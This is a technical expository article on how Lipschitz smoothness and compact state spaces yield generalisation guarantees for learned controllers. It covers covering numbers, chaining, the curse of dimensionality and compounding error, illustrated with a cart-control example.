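# Lipschitz policy classes on compact state spaces: how smoothness assumptions give generalisation guarantees for learned controllers

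## Learned controllers and the problem of unseen states

A Lipschitz policy class is a set of control rules that share one limit on how fast the chosen action can change as the state changes. Researchers in control theory and machine learning use these classes to prove that a controller trained on finitely many states will also do well in states missing from its training data. The proofs usually also assume that the states form a compact set, which means roughly that finitely many small patches cover all of them.

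Generalisation guarantees for learned controllers need smoothness assumptions because controllers in use almost always act on states that were not in their training data. A sensor that reports position and speed as real numbers, for example, will almost never report the same pair twice.

### A cart on a track

A motor has to bring a one-kilogram cart to rest in the middle of a straight track four metres long. Ten times a second, sensors measure the cart's position p and velocity v. Bumpers keep p between −2 and 2 metres, and a speed governor keeps v between −2 and 2 metres per second. The pair s = (p, v) is the *state*. The *action* a is the force, between −10 and 10 newtons, that the motor applies for the next tenth of a second. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. Away from the limits, the new position is about p + 0.1v and the new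 velocity is about v + 0.1a. If the wheels slip unpredictably, the dynamics give a probability distribution over next states instead of a single next state.

A *policy*, or controller, is a rule π that maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. For example, the policy π(p, v) = −2p − 3v pushes the cart back towards the middle and brakes it as it moves. Under the dynamics above, this policy brings the cart to rest in the middle.

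A *reward* is a number attached to each state and action, here 1 − |p|/2, which equals 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at either end. We compare policies by their value, the expected total reward from a given starting state. Two common methods keep this total finite. One adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps, the *horizon* H. The other multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Since rewards are at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) call the effective horizon in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving for the cart.

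The cart runs in *closed loop*, which means the force applied now changes the position and velocity the sensors measure next. The policy's actions therefore determine the states it encounters. The resulting record of states, actions and rewards is called a *trajectory*.

Much of the theory of such problems starts with a finite set of states. *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhry and Ren's notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade, describes a 1998 theorem of Kearns and Singh for that setting. A learner can find a nearly optimal policy from a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. The learner in effect explores the whole state space. The cart has infinitely many states, so a bound that grows with the number of states gives no guarantee for it.

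### Why a good training record is weak evidence

A single decision, considered apart from the closed loop, is a problem with a horizon of one. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ordinary classification is a problem of this kind, with the input as the state and the predicted label as the action. Suppose that a skilled operator has supplied the right force for each of N recorded states of the cart. Define the *loss* of a policy in a state as the difference between its force and the operator's, divided by 20 newtons so that it lies between 0 and 1. The same recording can then be used to score any number of policies. Chaudhry and Ren call this reuse of data the key to generalisation in ordinary supervised learning, and warn that sequential problems do not always allow it.

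The training loss is the average loss over the N recorded states. The loss that matters in use is the expected loss over the whole distribution from which those states come. The difference between the two is the *generalisation gap*.

For a policy fixed before the data were collected, the gap is rarely large. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, bounds the gap by √(log(2/δ) / 2N) with probability at least 1 − δ, where N is the number of sampled states. With 1,000 sampled states and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.043. It does not depend on the number of possible states, so it holds even when there are infinitely many.

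Learning, however, chooses the policy after seeing the sample, by searching through many candidates and keeping whichever did best on it. If 1,024 policies each choose the cart's direction by a fair coin flip in every state, on average one of them will push the right way throughout a sample of ten training states. On new states, it will still be right only half the time. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives a more extreme example, a predictor that stores the correct label of every training example and answers 0 everywhere else. Its training error is zero, but its true error is one half, because half of all inputs in the example should receive the label 1. A cart controller of this kind would replay the operator's force in exactly the recorded states and leave the motor off in all others, so in practice the motor would never run.

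A class of policies has the property of *uniform convergence* if, given enough data, the gap is probably small for every policy in the class at once. The guarantee then covers whichever policy the learner selects, so selection cannot invalidate it. For a finite class of M policies, the limit on the gap increases only modestly, to √(log(2M/δ) / 2N). With a million policies and the same 1,000 states, it rises from 0.043 to about 0.094. The formula gives no finite limit for an infinite class, such as the class of all policies that steer the cart using real-valued gains.

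Uniform convergence is a sufficient condition, but a controller may do well without it. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, acknowledges that the classical theory seems unable to explain why deep neural networks generalise as they do. A policy class too large for a uniform bound therefore removes one reason for confidence in a network, but doesn't prove that the network will drive badly.

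### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Even a cleverer learner would need some restriction on the policy class. Let s* be any state outside the training set. Because the training set is finite, the nearest recorded state lies at some distance ρ > 0 from s*. Now take a policy π that fits all the data, choose any action a, and replace π(s) within distance ρ of s* with (1 − λ)π(s) + λa, where λ falls linearly from 1 at s* to 0 at distance ρ. The altered policy still agrees with every recorded example, but its action at s* is a. A learner cannot tell from the data which of these policies the operator was following.

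A numerical limit on the policy's steepness constrains the action at s*, whereas continuity and differentiability do not. The alteration preserves continuity, and with a smoother blend it also preserves differentiability, but it makes the policy steeper because the action has to reach a within a distance of ρ. Suppose the operator's force changes by at most 3 newtons per unit of distance between states, and the nearest recorded state is 0.1 units from s*. The right force at s* is then within 0.3 newtons of the recorded one, on a motor with a range of 20 newtons.

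This is a version for controllers of the *no-free-lunch theorems*. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove one for problems with two labels. For any learner whose sample is smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution of inputs and a perfectly correct labelling on which, with probability at least 1/7, the learner has an error of at least 1/8. Their proof takes twice as many inputs as the learner has examples, and pairs each possible labelling with another that differs from it at a single unseen input. Both labellings produce the same training data, so the learner gives the same answer at that input for both and is wrong for one of them. Averaged over all labellings, it errs on half of the unseen inputs. A learner that began with a small class containing the correct labelling would have succeeded on the same task.

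David Wolpert proved the original No Free Lunch theorems in the 1990s. They state that, averaged over all possible problems with each equally likely, all learning algorithms do equally well on inputs outside the training set. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes them as a formal version of worries about inductive inference that go back at least to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who doubted that past regularities alone could justify expectations about the future.

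Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object to averaging over all problems with equal weight. Equal weighting assumes that every unseen label remains fifty-fifty however much data the learner has seen, which would make learning impossible. They accept a weaker conclusion, that no learner working from data alone succeeds on every problem where some other learner would. The argument about controllers needs only this weaker conclusion, and the construction around s* does not depend on any weighting of problems.

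They also argue that a method such as choosing the policy with the lowest training loss takes two inputs, the data and a class of candidates, and that its guarantees hold relative to that class. A Lipschitz policy class is one possible class of candidates. The theorems don't favour this class over others, so the reasons for choosing smoothness have to come from knowledge of the machine and its task. Wolpert lists a preference for smooth targets among the assumptions that scientists still argue over. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points to an alternative, a preference for labellings with a short description, which also suffices for learning when the data are simple.

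### Distance, steepness and compactness

Measuring the distance between states requires a choice, because position and velocity have different units. A *metric* is a function d that gives each pair of points a distance. This distance is zero only when the points coincide, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a detour through a third point. For the cart, one can add the difference in position, in metres, to the difference in velocity, in metres per second. The difference in position alone is not a metric on states, because a cart moving left and a cart moving right would be at distance zero whenever they were at the same position. A smooth policy would then have to choose the same action for both.

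A policy π is *Lipschitz* if there is a number L such that, for all states s and s′, the distance between π(s) and π(s′) is at most L times d(s, s′). The smallest such number is its Lipschitz constant, L_π. The policy −2p − 3v has L_π = 3 under the metric just described, because a one-unit change in velocity changes the force by 3 newtons and no other one-unit change in state changes it more. A policy that applies +10 newtons everywhere left of the middle and −10 newtons everywhere right of it is not Lipschitz for any L, because two states on opposite sides of the middle can be arbitrarily close while their forces differ by 20 newtons.

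Lipschitz continuity is stronger than both continuity and uniform continuity. A policy is *continuous* at a state if, for any limit on the change in action, all small enough changes in state keep the action within that limit. How small is small enough may vary from state to state. *Uniform continuity* requires a single threshold that works at every state for each limit. The *Lipschitz condition* also requires the change in action to be at most a fixed constant times the change in state, so halving the change in state halves the bound on the change in action. *Differentiability* alone does not guarantee this, because a differentiable function has a slope at every point but its slopes may be arbitrarily large. On an interval, a differentiable function is Lipschitz exactly when its slopes are bounded.

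| Function | Continuous | Uniformly continuous | Lipschitz | Differentiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin x, on the whole line | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| x², on the whole line | yes | no | no | yes |
| √x, on [0, 1] | yes | yes | no | not at 0 |
| absolute value of x, on [−1, 1] | yes | yes | yes | not at 0 |
| x^(3/2) sin(1/x), set to 0 at 0, on [0, 1] | yes | yes | no | yes |

A braking rule whose force grows with the square root of the distance to the stopping point is not Lipschitz, because its slope grows without bound as the cart approaches that point. The absolute value has a kink but is still Lipschitz. Similarly, a motor that caps commands at 10 newtons adds kinks to the policy but does not increase its Lipschitz constant.

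A metric space is *compact* if it is complete, meaning that every sequence whose points crowd together has a limit in the space, and if, for any chosen radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover it. The cart's rectangle of positions and velocities, edges included, is compact, but an endless track is not, because no finite number of one-metre intervals covers it. When a state consists of finitely many numbers, any bounded set that contains its edges is compact. When a state is a whole function, such as the temperature at every point along a heated rod, a set with both properties may not be compact, because covering it may take infinitely many small balls.

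### The standard argument

With these definitions the usual argument for a learned controller rests on four premises.

1. The state space and the action space are compact metric spaces.
2. Every policy in the class is Lipschitz in the state, with a constant L_π no greater than some number L chosen before anyone sees the data.
3. The loss lies in a bounded range and is Lipschitz in the action, so that nearly equal actions in the same state incur nearly equal losses.
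4. The training states are independent draws from the distribution of states that the controller will meet in use.

The conclusion is uniform convergence. For any accuracy ε and confidence 1 − δ, there is a sample size beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap is at most ε for all policies in the class at once. This sample size is the same for every distribution of states. The policy with the lowest training loss then has an expected loss within 2ε of the best in the class. The proof replaces the infinite class with a finite list of representatives, whose length is called a covering number.

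The order of events in premise 2 matters because any finite set of recorded forces, one for each state, fits some Lipschitz policy if L may grow as the data come in. A limit set afterwards therefore excludes nothing. If the limit is too low, however, the class may contain no good policy. With L = 0 it contains only constant forces, and a learner can choose among these from very little data, but none of them stops the cart. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe this as a trade-off between approximation error, the loss of the best policy in the class, and estimation error, the further loss from picking the wrong member of it. The four premises control only the estimation error. Premise 4 is the hardest to satisfy for a moving cart, because in closed loop the learned policy affects which states occur.

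Published guarantees combine these ingredients in several ways. *Reinforcement Learning with Function-Valued Action Spaces for Partial Differential Equation Control* (2018), which studies policies whose actions are functions, compares the covering number of a Lipschitz policy space with that of a policy space without the Lipschitz property. For controllers that imitate an expert, *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (2021) uses the covering radius of the training states, which is the greatest distance from any state in the region to the nearest training state.

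*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) aims to bound how badly a learned controller can violate a safety condition anywhere in a compact set, which is a stronger conclusion than the standard argument's bound on an average. This requires the violation to be Lipschitz in the state, a property it inherits from the policy and the other learned functions it depends on. The bound has a statistical part, from Hoeffding's inequality, and a geometric part, from the distance between a state and the nearest point checked. Balancing the two gives an error that shrinks like N^(−1/(d+2)), where d is the number of state variables. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data for the cart, which has two state variables, and 16,384 times as much for a drone with the usual twelve.

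## How compactness and a Lipschitz bound make a policy class small enough to learn

A Lipschitz class contains infinitely many policies, including one for every constant force between −10 and 10 newtons, so the Hoeffding bound for a class of M policies does not apply to it directly. But most policies in the class are nearly copies of one another. If two policies choose forces within a hundredth of a newton of each other in every state, scoring one on a sample in effect scores the other. The proof therefore uses a finite list that contains a near copy of every policy in the class. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to the list and adds a small allowance for the difference between a policy and its copy.

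### Covering numbers and metric entropy

Counting near copies requires a distance between policies, usually the *maximum norm*, which is the largest difference between two policies' actions in any state. A list of policies is an ε-cover of a class if every policy in the class lies within ε of some policy on the list. The *covering number* of the class is the length of its shortest ε-cover, and the *metric entropy* is the natural logarithm of the covering number.

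A state space X also has a covering number N(r, X), the smallest number of balls of radius r that cover it. N alone still means the number of samples. An interval of length 1 needs 1/(2r) balls, rounded up, because each ball covers a length of 2r. If the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one variable, each ball is a cube, and a unit cube with d state variables needs about (1/(2r))^d balls.

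Hoeffding's bound depends on the logarithm of the number of policies, M, rather than on M itself. For a list of 10³⁸ policies, this logarithm, the metric entropy, is only about 88.

### Building the list

Let X be compact and let each policy map a state to a single number between 0 and B. Adding 10 newtons to the cart's force puts it in this range, with B = 20. A policy that chooses at random between two actions also fits, with B = 1, because it can be described by the probability of one of them. *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2021) proves that the L-Lipschitz functions from X to [0, B] have an ε-cover with at most (8B/ε)^N(ε/(4L), X) members. The paper uses this bound for estimates of future reward, but it holds equally for policies. The proof has five steps.

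1. *Put a grid on the states.* Because X is compact, there are finitely many grid points x₁, …, x_m such that every state lies within ε/4L of one of them. Choose them more than ε/4L apart.
2. *Put a grid on the actions.* Choose levels between 0 and B so that every action lies within ε/8 of a level. At most 8B/ε levels are enough.
3. *Round.* Given a policy π, let y_i be the level nearest to π(x_i), for each grid point x_i.
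4. *Extend back to all states.* Define π̂(x) as the smallest of the numbers y_i + 2L·d(x, x_i). Each of these numbers, as a function of x, is a cone with its tip at x_i and slope 2L, so π̂ is 2L-Lipschitz.
5. *Add up the errors.* Take any state x and a grid point x_j within ε/4L of it. Between x and x_j, π changes by at most ε/4 and π̂ by at most ε/2. At x_j the two differ by at most ε/8. Altogether π̂(x) is within 7ε/8 of π(x).

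Step 5 requires π̂ to take the value y_j at x_j, which would fail if another cone were lower there. Since π is L-Lipschitz and rounding moves each value by at most ε/8, y_j is at most y_i + L·d(x_i, x_j) + ε/4. The grid points are more than ε/(4L) apart, so ε/4 is less than L·d(x_i, x_j), and the cone from x_i passes above y_j at x_j. The cones have slope 2L because rounding can push the values at two neighbouring grid points in opposite directions, and a cone of slope L from one point might then pass below the value at the other.

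The approximation π̂ depends only on the m rounded values, each of which has 8B/ε possible levels, so there are at most (8B/ε)^m such functions.

The smallest cover of X may contain points that are too close together for step 4. In that case, one can skip the extension, group the policies by their rounded values, and keep one policy from each group. Two policies in the same group differ by at most 3ε/4 in any state, so the bound still holds, and every policy on the list is now L-Lipschitz. *Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces via Approximate Lipschitz Extension* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2011) uses the same kind of construction with a finer grid of radius ε/8L, which doubles the entropy in one dimension.

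When an action has several components, such as a drone's four rotor speeds, we can build a list for each component and combine the lists. The entropies add, so four components have four times the entropy of one.

### From the list to a sample size

The finite-class bound combines Hoeffding's inequality with the *union bound*, which says that the probability of at least one failure among M policies is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. Solved for N, it guarantees that all M policies on the list have gaps of at most t, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

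N ≥ (log M + log(2/δ)) / 2t².

Each policy π in the class has a near copy π̂. If the loss changes by at most one unit per unit of action, the expected losses of π and π̂ differ by at most ε, and so do their training losses. The gap of π is then at most t + 2ε. This bound holds for every policy in the class, including the one the learner selects after seeing the data.

For example, let B = L = 1, ε = 0.1, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and let the states fill a unit cube under the maximum distance. The grid radius is ε/(4L) = 0.025, so each state variable needs 20 intervals. Each ball adds log 80, or about 4.38, to the entropy.

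| State variables | Balls | Entropy of the list | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 88 | 4,600 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,750 | 88,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 35,000 | 1.8 million |
| 6 | 64 million | 280 million | 14 billion |

Even if consecutive readings were independent, a sensor taking ten readings a second would need just under eight minutes to collect 4,600 readings, about two and a half hours to collect 88,000, and 44 years to collect 14 billion.

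The guaranteed gap in every row is 0.3, on a loss that runs from 0 to 1. This is a weak guarantee, because a policy that always chooses 0.5 has an expected loss of at most 0.5 without any training. Setting ε and t to 0.01 reduces the gap to 0.03, but the formula then gives 6.7 million samples even with a single state variable.

### A sharper count

The list allows any level at any grid point, so much of its length comes from combinations that no L-Lipschitz policy could produce, such as 0 at one grid point and 1 at its neighbour. Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov, who developed the theory of metric entropy in the 1950s, found a way of counting that leaves out most of these combinations.

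In the worked example with one state variable, we divide the interval into ten cells of length 0.1 and use the ten action levels 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. We approximate a policy by rounding its action at the centre of each cell to the nearest level and holding that level throughout the cell. Rounding changes the action by at most 0.05, and the original policy varies by at most 0.05 between the centre and the edge, so the error is at most 0.1. Neighbouring centres are 0.1 apart, so the policy's action changes by at most 0.1 between them, and the rounded level either stays the same or moves one step up or down. With ten choices for the first cell and three for each of the other nine, the list has at most 196,830 policies instead of 10³⁸. The approximations jump between cells, but the statistical argument doesn't require them to be smooth.

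The sample sizes fall to about 800 for one state variable, 5,700 for two and 55 million for six. *Reinforcement Learning with Function-Valued Action Spaces for Partial Differential Equation Control* contains a looser version of this count, in which each neighbouring cell can take at most nine levels.

For d state variables, this method gives an entropy of order (L/ε)^d + log(1/ε). The logarithm appears only once, for the starting cell, rather than as a factor for every ball as in the first construction. Gottlieb and colleagues require the state space to be connected, so that one can walk from any cell to any other through neighbours, and they require every subset of diameter 2r to fit inside a ball of radius r.

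No list of functions can be much shorter and still cover the class. Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, quote Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's lower bound, by which an ε-cover of the bounded 1-Lipschitz functions on X has at least 2^N(4ε, X) members. Choose points at least 4ε apart and let a function take either the value 2ε or the value −2ε at each of them. Every combination of values is possible with a Lipschitz constant of 1, because the values at two points differ by at most 4ε. Any two combinations differ by 4ε at some point, so no function can be within ε of both. The entropy must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of balls of radius 4ε needed to cover the state space.

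The *Arzelà–Ascoli theorem* also shows that the class has a finite cover, without counting the cover's members. By this theorem, a closed set of continuous functions on a compact space is compact in the maximum norm exactly when the functions have a common bound on their size and are *equicontinuous*, meaning that one threshold for "close enough" works for all of them. A common Lipschitz constant L gives such a threshold, because states within ε/L of each other always get actions within ε of each other. The class is also closed, because a limit of L-Lipschitz functions is L-Lipschitz. It is therefore compact, so it has a finite ε-cover for every ε.

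The theorem also shows that the Lipschitz condition is stronger than necessary. Suppose every policy in a class changes its action by at most the square root of the distance between states, as the square-root braking rule does in suitable units. Such a class is equicontinuous and can be learned, but the cells must have a radius of order ε² instead of ε, which raises the entropy to order (1/ε)^(2d).

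### What breaks when a premise fails

On an endless track, where the state space is unbounded, a smooth policy can push left or right independently at every hundredth metre. This allows infinitely many combinations, and by the lower bound no finite list covers them. For any sample size N, some distribution spreads the cart evenly over far more than N of these places. A policy can then match the operator at every sampled place and push the wrong way at all the others, so no sample size works for every distribution.

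A guarantee may still hold for particular distributions. If the cart spends 99% of its time within 50 metres of the middle, one can cover that stretch and add 0.01 to the bound on the expected loss, with a similar allowance for the training loss. The required sample size then depends on how quickly the distribution thins out away from the middle. *Limit Distribution Theory for the Smooth 1-Wasserstein Distance with Applications* (2021) obtains convergence results for unbounded distributions by using a stricter definition of dimension.

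The covering argument doesn't use completeness, the other half of compactness. Von Luxburg and Bousquet assume only that, for every radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover the space. Removing the end points of the track would therefore not change any of the sample sizes above.

The guarantee requires a single Lipschitz constant L for the whole class. Each of the policies sin(kx), for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., is Lipschitz on a bounded interval, but no constant works for all of them, and no finite list of policies contains a close match for every one. Under the sharper count, the sample size grows roughly as L^d. With six state variables (d = 6), doubling L multiplies the sample size by about 64, and if L has no limit, it becomes infinite.

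A learner can choose L after seeing the data if the bound accounts for that choice. Gottlieb and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all L ≥ 1 at once, with an error term that increases with L. The learner can then minimise the training loss plus this term, a method known as *structural risk minimisation*. This method selects a steeper policy only when it reduces the training loss by more than it increases the error term.

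Covering numbers work here, but an older measure of complexity, the *pseudo-dimension*, fails because it is infinite even when L is fixed, as Gottlieb and colleagues point out. The pseudo-dimension of a class is the largest number of states at which its policies can realise every pattern of "above" and "below" chosen thresholds. For example, policies can realise every pattern around a threshold of 0.5 at a thousand states spaced 0.001 apart on a unit interval, even if they stay within L/2,000 of the threshold. Such variations do not increase the covering number once they are smaller than ε.

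**Non-compact actions.** If the motor could apply any force, even the constant policies would need an infinite list. The loss, measured in newtons, would also be unbounded, so Hoeffding's inequality would not apply. Capping the motor's force solves both problems.

Bounding the actions is not enough when each action is itself a function, such as a temperature for every point on a heated wall. A bounded set of functions need not be compact, so the proof can fail even with a single state. *Reinforcement Learning with Function-Valued Action Spaces* adds a second smoothness condition, under which nearby points on the wall get similar temperatures. If log N(ε) is the entropy of the policies for one point on the wall, the entropy for the whole wall is at most of order (L/ε)^d + log N(ε), where d is now the dimension of the wall. For a class that treats each patch of the wall separately, the bound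 is of order (L/ε)^d · log N(ε/2). If the wall is two-dimensional and log N(ε) is of order 1/ε, halving ε multiplies the bound by about four for the smooth class and eight for the other. In the paper's simulations, which had up to 256 controllable temperatures, a network that received each heater's location as an input outperformed networks that did not. The paper did not prove that the best policies for these tasks are smooth in this sense.

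### Chaining

So far the proof has used one list at one scale. At a fine scale the list is very long, and many of its members are almost identical. The union bound doesn't account for this similarity, but Richard Dudley's method of *chaining* does.

Build covers at a series of scales, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Each policy has a near copy at every scale, so one can write it as its coarsest copy plus a series of corrections, each leading from one copy to the next finer one. There are many possible corrections at a fine scale, but they are all small. A correction of size at most u has an average over N samples that typically strays from its expected value by only about u/√N. With M corrections of this size, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a deviation of order u√(log M / N). Adding these terms over all scales gives *Dudley's entropy integral*. In the version that von Luxburg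 and Bousquet prove, the bound is

2ε + (4√2/√N) ∫ √(log N(u)) du,

where N(u) is the covering number of the class at scale u and the integral runs from ε/4 upwards. It bounds the *Rademacher average*, which measures how well the best-fitting policy in the class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the sampled states. The generalisation gap is at most about twice the Rademacher average, plus a term of order 1/√N.

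With a single scale, optimally balancing ε against the sampling error gives a gap of order N^(−1/(d+2)), up to logarithmic factors. This is the rate in *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control*, and chaining improves it in every dimension.

| State variables | Gap with one scale | Gap with chaining | Data to halve the gap: one scale | Data to halve the gap: chaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
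| 1 | N^(−1/3) | N^(−1/2) | 8 times | 4 times |
| 2 | N^(−1/4) | log N · N^(−1/2) | 16 times | slightly over 4 times |
| 3 | N^(−1/5) | N^(−1/3) | 32 times | 8 times |
| 6 | N^(−1/8) | N^(−1/6) | 256 times | 64 times |

In three or more dimensions, N^(−1/d) is the best possible rate for uniform convergence over this class. Von Luxburg and Bousquet show this by drawing two independent samples of N states each. The largest possible gap between a 1-Lipschitz function's averages on the two samples equals the smallest average distance achievable by pairing their states one-to-one. When the states are spread through a d-dimensional cube, even nearest neighbours are about N^(−1/d) apart, so no pairing can have a much smaller average distance.

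### The curse of dimensionality

The exponent 1/d in these rates is an instance of the *curse of dimensionality*, the mathematician Richard Bellman's name for difficulty that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Neither a better proof of uniform convergence nor a better learning algorithm would remove it.

We can divide the unit cube into k^d cells of side 1/k. We set the operator's action to 0.5 on the boundary of every cell and let it rise or fall towards the centre with slope 1, with a coin flip deciding the direction in each cell. Every such operator is 1-Lipschitz. If the states are uniformly distributed and the sample has half as many states as there are cells, at least half the cells contain no sampled state. Any learner has to guess the direction in those cells, as in the no-free-lunch argument. Halving the width of the cells halves these errors but multiplies the number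 of cells by 2^d, so a learner needs about 2^d times as much data to halve its unavoidable error.

This argument establishes how fast the data requirement grows, but it gives much smaller numbers than the worked example. With six variables and ten cells along each side, it shows that a learner given half a million samples may still have an average loss of about 0.004. That is far below the gap of 0.3 for which the first covering bound gave 14 billion samples. That many samples are enough for the guarantee, but nobody has shown that a learner needs so many.

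The same growth appears when a controller learns from its own rewards. Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir (2026), in *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data*, study a method that repeatedly fits estimates of future reward to recorded transitions. When the dynamics are deterministic and the learner restarts from randomly drawn states, the final policy's loss falls as N^(−1/(d_S + d_A + 2)), up to logarithmic factors, where d_S and d_A are the dimensions of the state and the action. They prove that no learner can improve this exponent with this kind of data. For the cart, which has two state variables and one force, halving the loss at this rate takes 32 times as much data.

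The usual reply is that real data rarely fill the whole space. Under the policy −2p − 3v, for example, the cart's states move towards the line v = −p. Any starting state is the sum of a part along that line and a part along v = −2p. Away from the limits on position and speed, each time step multiplies the first part by 0.9 and the second by 0.8. After two seconds, about 12% of the first part and 1% of the second remain. So most recorded states lie close to a one-dimensional set, which takes far fewer balls to cover than the full rectangle.

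Gottlieb and colleagues measure this with the *doubling dimension*, the base-2 logarithm of the smallest λ such that every ball in the space can be covered by λ balls of half its radius. A d-dimensional cube under the maximum distance has doubling dimension d, but a curved surface in a space with hundreds of variables may have a doubling dimension close to 2. Their bound also covers data that lie only near such a surface. If moving the sampled states by an average distance α produces a set of doubling dimension β, the bound has β in the exponent and an extra error proportional to Lα.

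Data in a thin band around a line can be covered like a one-dimensional set only while the covering balls are wider than the band. With smaller balls, the number needed grows as it does for a two-dimensional region. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, show that the distance between a sample and its distribution can shrink at very different rates at different sample sizes for this reason. A learner may therefore improve quickly at first and more slowly later.

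There is some practical evidence that the worst case is not typical. Domingues and colleagues cite successful uses of methods based on distances between states in tasks with about ten dimensions, including the scheduling of HIV drugs. But low-dimensional data help only when the new states come from the same distribution as the old ones. The cart's states cluster near v = −p because of the policy that was driving it. A different policy may take the cart to parts of the rectangle where the data are sparse.

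### Smooth in the state or smooth in the parameters

Many papers use "Lipschitz policy class" for a different condition, which limits how much the action can change when the policy's parameters change. They describe each policy π_θ by a list θ of p parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. They then assume that, in every state, the actions of π_θ and π_θ′ differ by at most Λ times the largest difference between corresponding parameters, where Λ is the Lipschitz constant for this condition.

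A policy can be Lipschitz in its parameter θ without being Lipschitz in the state x, and vice versa. The policy that applies θ newtons in the left half of the track and −θ newtons in the right half is Lipschitz in θ, but it jumps at the middle for every nonzero θ, so it is not Lipschitz in x. Conversely, sin(x + 1/θ) is 1-Lipschitz in x for every θ between 0 and 1, but at any fixed x the action oscillates ever faster as θ approaches 0, so the policy is not Lipschitz in θ.

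Covering the class is much simpler when the policies are smooth in their parameters. If each of the p parameters lies between −R and R, a grid with at most RΛ/ε values per parameter, rounded up, has a policy within ε of every policy in the class. The entropy is then at most p · log(RΛ/ε), with the same rounding, which is of order p log(1/ε). The dimension of the state does not appear in this bound, and the state space needn't be compact, or even have a metric, as long as the Lipschitz constant Λ holds in every state.

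For the cart, the policies −k₁p − k₂v with both gains between 0 and 3 are all 3-Lipschitz in the state. Changing each gain by at most 0.5 changes the force by at most 2 newtons, a tenth of the motor's range. Three values for each gain are therefore enough, and nine policies cover the class. With the same tolerances as in the worked example, about 300 samples guarantee a gap of at most 0.3. For the class of all 3-Lipschitz policies on the cart's rectangle, the first covering bound requires at least 288 balls and more than 63,000 samples.

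For large networks, either bound can be the smaller one. With a million parameters and RΛ/ε equal to a million, the parameter-based bound is about 690 million samples at these tolerances. For 1-Lipschitz policies, the sharper count gives 55 million samples with six state variables and 55 trillion with twelve. If a class satisfies both conditions, the smaller bound applies.

In *Rate-Optimal Policy Optimization for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, Sherman, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study policies that choose each action with a probability that depends on a sum of past estimates of future loss. When the estimates are linear in d known features, d parameters are enough to describe the sum, however many rounds of learning have passed. Earlier algorithms clipped each estimate to keep it within a sensible range. A sum of clipped estimates can no longer be described by d parameters, so the description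 grows with every round and the covering number becomes too large for the proof. Sherman and colleagues add an initial phase of exploration that makes clipping unnecessary.

Even with a small parametric class, the rate of convergence can depend on the action dimension d_A. Haußmann and colleagues obtain a loss of order N^(−1/2), up to logarithms, for classes of very low entropy when there are finitely many actions. With continuous actions and errors that are only Lipschitz in the action, the rate slows to N^(−1/(d_A + 2)), because the data almost never contain the exact action the learned policy takes.

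Smoothness in the parameters also doesn't limit how much the action changes between neighbouring states. It can guarantee a small average loss on new states from the same distribution, but a tiny error in a sensor reading may still cause a large change in the policy's action. In closed loop, that change in action alters the next state, and a bound on L_π limits how large the change in action can be.

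## From single decisions to whole trajectories

The bounds so far apply to one decision at a time. A controller that runs a cart for five seconds makes 50 decisions, and each one affects the states that follow. A guarantee for the whole run has to bound the gap for the *return*, the total reward along a trajectory.

Let g be the dynamics, so that taking action a in state s leads to state g(s, a). Under a policy π, the next state is f_π(s) = g(s, π(s)), and applying f_π t times gives the state after t steps. The return over H steps therefore depends on up to H nested copies of f_π, and nesting can turn simple functions into very complicated ones.

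Suppose the state x is a number between 0 and 1 and the action is the next state. The policies r(1 − |2x − 1|) have a single parameter r between 0 and 1, and the graph of each has one peak, of height r. With r = 1, the state after two steps, as a function of the starting state, has two peaks. After three steps it has four, and after ten steps it has 512. By then, two starting states less than a thousandth apart can be at opposite ends of the interval.

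### How a small difference in action grows

The covering argument works only if policies with nearly the same actions have nearly the same return. Let π and π̂ be two policies whose actions differ by at most η in every state. Both start from the same state, and e(t) is the distance between their states after t steps.

The two actions at step t differ by at most L_π e(t) + η. The first term is there because the policies now act in different states, and the second because they may disagree even in the same state. The dynamics multiply this difference by at most L_u and the existing distance by at most L_x. So

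e(t+1) ≤ K e(t) + L_u η, where K = L_x + L_u L_π.

Since e(0) = 0, the first few bounds are L_u η, then L_u η(1 + K), then L_u η(1 + K + K²). In general

e(t) ≤ L_u η (K^t − 1)/(K − 1) if K ≠ 1, and e(t) ≤ L_u η t if K = 1.

The distance never exceeds L_u η/(1 − K) when K is below 1, however long the run, but the bound grows exponentially when K is above 1. In imitation learning, where one policy is an expert and the other its copy, this growth is known as compounding error. If the reward changes by at most L_r per unit of distance between states, the rewards at step t differ by at most L_r e(t). These bounds require only one of the two policies to be Lipschitz.

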